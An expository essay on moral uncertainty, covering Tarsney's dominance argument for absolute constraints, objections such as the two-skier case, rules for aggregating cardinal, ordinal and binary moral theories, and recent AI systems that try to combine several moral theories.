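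The man with the tickets shows how this works. Suppose the total value of each option is its own payoff plus some unknown background amount, which is the same whatever he does. If he made no promise, the game can reach a given level that painting misses only if the background amount falls within a particular range 15 units wide, because 15 is the difference between the two afternoons. Let m be the highest probability that it falls within any range of that width. The game's advantage at any level is then at most (1 − p)m, while the chance that he promised gives painting an advantage of p. So painting dominates if:

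p ≥ m / (1 + m)

With no background uncertainty, m is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, as before. If the background amount is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 1,500 units, m is 0.01 and the threshold is just under 0.01. If the game were 30 units better than painting, the threshold would be almost 0.02, so a larger sacrifice now justifies a larger risk.

Tarsney lists further effects in another footnote. The threshold can come arbitrarily close to zero. It is lower for graver violations if the theory gives them lower values, but not if every violation counts as −∞. The argument also now works if either fulfilling a duty has positive value or violating it has negative value, whereas before it needed both. That would remove the difficulty about people who go a day without killing anyone.

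All this depends on whether an absolutist has the right kind of background uncertainty. Tarsney argues that anyone who judges options partly by the total value of the resulting world must have it, since nobody knows how much value the world contains. But someone who thinks the reasons for going to a game have nothing to do with how happy people were in ancient Rome can know nothing about the Romans' happiness and be just as sure how her options compare. Tarsney says he has no space to defend the assumption that deontologists, who accept constraints, have this uncertainty. A very low threshold would also bring back some of the paralysis that dominance was meant to prevent, because even driving to the game carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian.

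Tarsney's confidence that dominance is all that rationality requires has varied. In 2020 he presented this view as a possible general theory of choice under uncertainty. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) argues that rationality permits many attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most thoroughgoing forms of both fanaticism and its opposite. Fanaticism here means letting arbitrarily small probabilities outweigh anything if the stakes are high enough. He now treats dominance as a minimum requirement that applies to a person's whole plan as well as to each choice within it. The book leaves absolute constraints aside.

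### Two skiers and one bullet

Jackson and Smith's best-known objection applies to any threshold. In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. She is certain that she ought to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others and that she must never kill an innocent person, even one who poses a threat. She doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

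Suppose each skier has a 0.49 chance of being innocent, independently of the other. With a threshold of 0.5, she ought to shoot one skier, and she ought to shoot the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.51², or about 0.74, so it seems she ought not to shoot both. This conflicts with the very plausible principle that if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both.

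Tarsney answers that we should assess each choice separately. The sniper ought to shoot both skiers simply because she ought to shoot each, and the figure of 0.74 is irrelevant. He argues that deontologists already think this way. They typically hold that a person must not lie now even if that is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. If they refuse to trade off wrongs across choices, they have no reason to give a value to a combination of choices, and without such values one combination can't dominate another.

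An absolutist who accepts this will have trouble with the requirement in Tarsney's 2026 book that a person's whole plan not be dominated. The two positions are consistent, because the book is about the value of outcomes, but she would have to say that plans have no value of their own to compare.

Jackson and Smith then imagine a sniper so skilled that she can kill both skiers with one bullet. That looks like a single act with a 0.74 chance of killing an innocent person. Tarsney says she still makes two choices, because she can control independently whether each skier dies. He compares her with someone facing four buttons. One sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, another steals $1000 from a corporation and gives it to GiveDirectly, a third does both, and the last does neither. This person presses only one button, but it is natural to say that she decides two things.

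Now suppose the only shot the sniper can take would kill both skiers. She then has only one choice to make, and the risk of 0.74 is too high to permit it. So she may kill both skiers with one bullet only if she could also have shot them separately, even though the bullet, the victims and the risk are the same either way. Tarsney calls this "extremely counterintuitive" and counts it against his view. He also admits that he has no worked-out account of how to count choices, and that this may be fatal to it.

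### A thousand small risks

He thinks any absolutist will have to pay a price at least this high, and gives an argument with eight premises to show it:

1. Someone may run a 0.01 risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten innocent people for certain.
2. If so, a thousand people may each do this separately, with different lives at risk.
3. If so, one person may do it a thousand times in her life.
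4. If so, she may do it a thousand times at once. (Tarsney imagines an alien with a thousand fingers and a button for each.)
5. If so, she may make the thousand choices and carry them all out by pressing one master button.
6. If so, she may press the master button when there are no other buttons, so that she makes only one choice.
7. If so, she may press it when the risks are linked in such a way that exactly ten innocent people will die.
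8. If so, she may press it even if she knows who the ten are.

It follows that she may kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, so absolutism is false. Even in the second premise, the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 0.99996.

Rejecting the first premise leads to paralysis. A stricter threshold might forbid a risk of 0.01, but the argument also works with a smaller risk and more people saved. If we reject the third, someone may be forbidden to take a risk that everyone else may take, because she has used up her lifetime's allowance. If we reject the seventh, she may act when she will almost certainly kill somebody, will kill ten people on average and might kill a thousand, but not when she will kill exactly ten. If we reject the eighth, she may kill the ten if she avoids learning their names.

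Tarsney thinks the absolutist should reject the sixth premise. This fits his answer about the skiers, because the thousand risks count separately when the agent has a thousand choices and together when she has only one. But rejecting the premise means that removing a thousand buttons she was never going to press could turn a permissible act into an absolutely forbidden one. He considers the argument fairly compelling, and it seems a stronger reason to doubt absolutism than the worry about arbitrary thresholds that he set out to answer.

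### Giving up the infinities

A deontologist can avoid most of these problems by giving violations finite values. In *Duty and Doubt*, Seth Lazar argues that deontologists can compare the strength of their reasons and should weight each reason by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a promise to Petunia is 135 units worse than keeping it, and that painting needlessly is 15 units worse than not painting. Painting then has the higher expected value if p is above 0.1. For a wrong that is 14,985 units worse than its alternative, the threshold is 0.001. The thresholds follow from the values, so graver wrongs have lower ones.

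Lazar distinguishes reasons that can justify an act from reasons that can require one, so he does not think that people must always maximise expected value. He thinks a person may divert a runaway trolley from ten people towards two. She may also save her own son from one trolley instead of saving ten strangers from another. But she may not save her son by diverting a trolley towards two people. If reasons had only one kind of strength, these judgments would be inconsistent, because saving her son would matter more than saving the ten, which would matter more than not killing the two. On Lazar's account, saving ten people is enough to justify killing two but can't require her to let her son die, whereas the duty not to kill the two can.

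He also objects to rules that ignore improbable possibilities. Suppose a firefighter deciding whether to start a controlled burn may ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.01. She could divide "the weather turns bad" into combinations of wind and temperature so specific that each has a probability below 0.01, ignore them all, and light the fire.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists Tarsney's 2018 paper among the proposals that ignore small chances of violating a duty. That is only partly fair. Dominance depends on the total probability of doing wrong, so dividing up the ways in which it could happen makes no difference. A risk below the threshold also still counts. If the man expected to enjoy painting exactly as much as the game, any chance that he had promised would make painting the dominant option.

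Tarsney objects that assigning finite values gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. He thinks the result is less attractive than either utilitarianism or a strict Kantian view, because it sacrifices simplicity to fit some dubious intuitions. Lazar can reply that much of deontology survives. If each person has especially strong reasons not to do wrong herself, she still may not kill one person to stop others from killing several. But if killing an innocent person has a finite weight, it seems that saving enough lives would justify it, which an absolutist can't accept.

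## How can theories of different form be combined, by a person or an AI system?

An absolutist who refuses to give killing a finite weight may also refuse to give it an infinite one, because she thinks her theory has no scale of value. If she is right, someone torn between her theory and utilitarianism can't use an exchange rate to compare them, because only utilitarianism has values to convert.

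Cardinal theories, such as utilitarianism, measure how much better one option is than another. Ordinal theories only rank options. MacAskill reads Kant this way, as holding that murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but that it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Binary theories only sort options into permissible and impermissible. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney gives the example of an extreme libertarianism that consists entirely of prohibitions and treats everything else as equally acceptable. He adds that commonsense morality is messier than any of these. It allows exact comparisons between numbers of people helped but only rough ones between works of art, and its ban on punishing the innocent isn't quantitative at all.

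An aggregation rule combines several theories' assessments into one, weighting each by our credence in the theory. No familiar rule suits all three forms. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, we have to multiply each option's value by a credence, and we can't multiply "second best" or "forbidden" by 0.3. My Favourite Option works with any theory that identifies some options as permissible, but it ignores how much is at stake according to the theories that measure stakes. Tarsney considers three ways of dealing with this problem and finds serious faults in all of them.

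### Adding numbers

We could give numbers to the theories that lack them, which Tarsney calls structural enrichment. MacAskill does this with Borda scores, which come from a voting rule. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. MacAskill then rescales all the theories to equal variance, multiplies each theory's values by the credence in that theory, and adds up the results for each option.

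In an example invented for this report, a friend asks what you think of her dreadful novel, and you divide your credence between two ordinal theories, one centred on honesty and the other on kindness.

| Theory | Credence | Tell the truth | Say nothing | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.55 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Kindness | 0.45 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted score | | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.1 |

Saying nothing has the highest Borda score. But if lying were impossible, each theory would give one of the remaining options 1 and the other −1, and telling the truth would score 0.1 overall while saying nothing would score −0.1. So the possibility of lying changes which of the other two options you should choose, even though lying is worse than saying nothing on both theories.

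This might make sense if the rankings were clues to hidden quantities. Since the kindness theory ranks even a lie above the truth, perhaps the truth is much worse than silence on that theory. But if the theory is ordinal, one option can be worse than another but not "much worse". Tarsney had made this objection to Borda scoring in 2019, and proposed comparing options in pairs instead. His rule rejects an option only if some rival beats it and also does at least as well against every other option. Here, telling the truth passes this test and the other two options fail, whether or not lying is possible.

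Tarsney's second objection in 2019 was that the scores depend on how options are counted. Lying to your friend could count as one option, or as one for each lie you could tell her. MacAskill proposes a measure that assigns sizes to sets of options, so that dividing an option into smaller ones makes no difference, but Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would give sensible results.

Ties also cause trouble. Suppose there are a million options, and ten ordinal theories agree on which hundred are worth considering. Nine of the theories rank all the other options in detail, while the tenth treats them as equally bad. After rescaling, each step between two of the good options counts for about 58 times as much on the tenth theory as on the others. Tarsney says this guarantees the tenth theory its first choice even if you give it a credence of only 1%. That is too strong, because at 1% the other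 nine could still outweigh it if they agreed. But the tenth theory does gain a lot of influence, only because it is indifferent between options that nobody should choose.

Any set of numbers that preserves an ordinal theory's ranking fits the theory equally well, so choosing one set adds something arbitrary to the theory. Tarsney puts little weight on this objection because Borda scores have some attractive mathematical properties. He is more concerned about the technical problems and the difficulty of extending the method to theories with infinite values or several dimensions of value.

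### Throwing numbers away

The opposite approach, structural depletion, uses only the information that every theory provides. If the only shared information is which options are permissible, the obvious rule is My Favourite Option. In Tarsney's example, Alice has to choose between two options. She has a credence of 0.49 in hedonism, on which the second option is better by 1. She has the same credence in a theory that also values beauty, on which the first option is better by 100. Both theories value pleasure in the same way, so these numbers are on one scale. She gives the remaining 0.02 to an ordinal theory that ranks the second option higher.

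If we discard the cardinal theories' numbers, the second option wins by 0.51 to 0.49. A theory Alice barely believes then decides the result, even though together the two cardinal theories favor the first option by a wide margin and she is almost certain that one of them is true.

Depletion can also lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse on every theory. Suppose she gives equal credence to three cardinal theories and faces three choices, each between an option that two theories favour and one that only the third favours. In each cell, the first number is the value of the majority option and the second is the value of the alternative.

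| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 10 |
| Second choice | 0 or 10 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Third choice | 1 or 0 | 0 or 10 | 1 or 0 |
| Total | 2 or 10 | 2 or 10 | 2 or 10 |

She has to choose the majority's option every time, which gives her a total of 2 on each theory when she could have had 10 on each. This objection doesn't require the theories' values to be comparable. If we multiply all of one theory's values by a thousand, the total she could have had on that theory is still five times the total she gets.

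People don't treat factual doubt this way. Someone who always chose the option most likely to be best would drink coffee that had a 0.49 chance of being poisoned. A defender of depletion therefore has to use the numbers when the doubt is about facts but discard them when it is about morality. It is hard to see what justifies this difference when the numbers are available in both cases.

### Combining like with like

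Tarsney tentatively prefers multi-stage aggregation, which combines similar theories first. In his example, saboteurs have cut the brakes on Carl's truck, which is heading for five people trapped in an alley. Betty, on a nearby roof with a bazooka, can save the five only by destroying the truck. That would kill Carl, who is innocent, and destroy a dozen priceless artworks and the only score of a newly discovered Beethoven symphony.

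Each death is a loss of 20 hedons. Destroying the art is a loss of only 10, since people could get nearly as much pleasure from other works, but on a theory that also values beauty, the loss is 200 greater. Betty also has some credence in two binary theories that disagree about killing innocent people who threaten others.

| Theory | Credence | Shoot | Don't shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure matters | 0.30 | −30 | −100 |
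| Pleasure and beauty matter | 0.30 | −230 | −100 |
| Kill innocent threats to save others | 0.25 | permissible | impermissible |
| Never kill innocent threats | 0.15 | impermissible | permissible |

In the first stage, Betty combines the two cardinal theories by expected choiceworthiness:

Shoot: 0.3 × (−30) + 0.3 × (−230) = −78

Don't shoot: 0.3 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−100) = −60

So the two theories together favour not shooting. In the second stage, she treats them as a single theory that forbids shooting, with a credence of 0.6, and applies My Favourite Option. Shooting has a 0.25 chance of being permissible and not shooting has a 0.75 chance, so she should not shoot. If she had applied My Favourite Option to the four theories separately, the result would have been to shoot, by 0.55 to 0.45, because the 200 units of beauty would not have counted. The same procedure selects the first option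 for Alice, by 0.98 to 0.02.

This raises the question of which theories to combine first. Tarsney was at first inclined to allow any number of stages, but he gave this up because the order of combination would be arbitrary and the procedure too complicated to be a basic requirement of rationality. He now proposes a two-stage view:

1. Find the aggregation rule that makes the best use of the information each theory provides.
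2. Combine all the theories that share a best rule, using that rule.
3. Combine the results with the remaining theories, using the rule that is best for theories with only the minimum of structure.

Tarsney's guiding idea is that we should neither discard relevant information nor invent any. But the last step discards the size of the difference between the cardinal theories' scores. Those theories would have counted for 0.6 against shooting even if the scores had been −60.01 and −60. Because 0.6 is more than half, Betty's two binary theories could not have changed the result even if they had agreed.

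When one class of theories has more than half of a person's credence and favours a single option, the two-stage view agrees with Tarsney's earlier suggestion of acting on the favourite class. The two views can differ when no class has a majority. Suppose Betty's cardinal theories had a combined credence of only 0.4, and both binary theories favoured shooting. The favourite class would still forbid shooting, but the two-stage view would permit it by 0.6 to 0.4.

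The two-stage view doesn't always avoid the bad series of choices either. If the three theories in that example are comparable, a person can combine them in the first stage and will not end up with 2 on each. But if no two of them are comparable, she combines them only in the second stage, by majority, and makes the same three mistakes. Tarsney acknowledges that a method avoids this result only if it compares theories the same way from one choice to the next.

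### A principle that is hard to satisfy

MacAskill's main objection to multi-stage aggregation is that it violates a principle he calls Updating Consistency. Suppose an option is best overall and also best according to a particular theory. If you become more confident in that theory, without changing your relative confidence in the others, the option should still be best overall.

In his counterexample, an ordinal theory with a credence of 4/9 ranks three options, A, B and C, from best to worst. Two comparable cardinal theories have credences of 2/9 and 3/9. The first gives A, B and C values of 20, 10 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 10 and 20. If we combine the cardinal theories first, A scores 40/9, B scores 50/9 and C scores 60/9. They jointly favour C, which wins because their combined credence is 5/9.

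Now suppose you reject the first cardinal theory completely. The ordinal theory's credence rises to 4/7 and the other cardinal theory's to 3/7. A therefore goes from losing to winning because you lost all confidence in a theory on which it was the best option. Conversely, becoming more confident in that theory would make A lose.

Tarsney replies that the rival approaches violate the principle too. Suppose the two sets of cardinal values come from one theory, and an uncertain fact determines which set applies. Almost everyone would first calculate the theory's expected values given that uncertainty, then combine the theory with the ordinal one. They would therefore choose C before ruling out the first possibility and A afterwards, whether they added numbers to the ordinal theory or removed them from the cardinal one.

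MacAskill's own method can violate the principle even without factual doubt. Suppose two comparable theories agree that option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0. Option C is worth 0 on the first theory, which has credence 0.4, and minus a billion on the second, which has credence 0.3. A third theory, not comparable with these, has the remaining 0.3 and favours B. Because of the extreme value, rescaling leaves the first two theories with almost no influence, so B wins. If you then reject the second theory, A wins, even though A was best on the theory you rejected.

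We could avoid all such cases only by calculating a single expected value over every combination of moral theory and fact. That would override risk-averse theories, and it would require all theories to be comparable with one another on the basis of their content, which Tarsney finds very implausible. His reply works as a defence against MacAskill, whose case for Borda scoring relies partly on this principle. But the result is still strange, and someone who finds the principle compelling could conclude that all three approaches are wrong.

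### Machines with more than one moral theory

Programmers who want an AI system to take account of several moral theories face the same choice between adding the theories' numbers, discarding them and combining theories in groups. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained small agents by trial and error on simple grid versions of the trolley problem. They represented each theory as a function that scores every action, so all the theories they used were cardinal. They suggested using Borda scores for theories that are not cardinal.

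They tested two rules. Under Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes, and a separate learning program for each theory casts them to get the best results by that theory's standards. The votes are then weighted by the theory's credence. When the agent faced a single choice of whether to divert the trolley, it always followed the theory with the higher credence, no matter how many people were on the track. It also never chose a compromise that was second best on both theories. Depletion has the same faults, but here they arose even though the theories gave numerical values. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many lives the second would threaten, the programs learned to save votes, and the stakes began to affect the agent's choices.

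The other rule, a version of variance normalisation, accounted for the stakes and led the agent to the compromise. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, the agent in many cases stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing, even though it never chose doomsday. Tarsney published the same kind of objection to variance normalisation in the same year. Ecoffet and Lehman don't cite him, and take their framework from MacAskill.

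In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) applied MacAskill's approach to language models. They don't cite Tarsney either. They trained three models, one each on examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based judgments. Their rule merges comparable theories, gives Borda scores to ordinal ones, rescales everything and adds the results with equal weights. On a test of commonsense moral judgments, the combination was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the best single model. Three doctoral students in philosophy also assessed it on 16 pairs of actions and approved 14 of its answers, compared with 13 for Delphi, a model trained directly on people's moral judgments. That difference is too small to mean much, and the tests included no moral dilemmas.

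The rescaling also has a drawback that the tests could not reveal. Takeshita and colleagues rescale over only the available options. When there are two options, this makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so with three equally weighted theories the rule is a majority vote. It would choose 2/2/2 over 10/10/10 in Tarsney's series of choices.

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, let each theory keep its own form, so utilitarianism can use numbers while an absolute ban on stealing uses only true and false. The designers rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of giving them credences. For each way a plan could turn out, the program counts an objection if, on some theory, another plan would have turned out better and was also the better choice in advance. It drops the objection if a higher-ranked theory favours the original plan.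 The program then weights the remaining objections by the probability of each outcome and picks the plan with the lowest total.

In the test case, Hal will probably die without insulin and can take some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. When Hal's interests and Carla's had equal rank, the program chose a plan in which Hal takes the insulin, with an objection score of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raised the score to 0.237 but did not change the plan. When Carla's interests ranked above Hal's, the program chose a plan that put her at no risk.

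This design doesn't need invented numbers for the ban, but it ignores the size of the stakes when it compares theories. An objection counts the same whether the other plan was better by 1 or by 100, so with equal ranks the program would give Alice the wrong option. With unequal ranks, a tiny advantage on the higher theory can block an objection based on an enormous loss on the lower one. But the program evaluates whole plans and first eliminates any plan that is worse than another on some theory and better on none, so it would reject 2/2/2 if it faced Tarsney's three choices as a single plan.

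A more recent system does not combine the theories' verdicts. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 450 cases to identify which moral theories best explain the decision in each, and they report an accuracy of 88.89%. The classifier gives consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics weights that add up to 1. These weights are not credences, because they measure how well each theory fits a case rather than how likely it is to be true. A user who wants a final verdict can select whichever theory she prefers.
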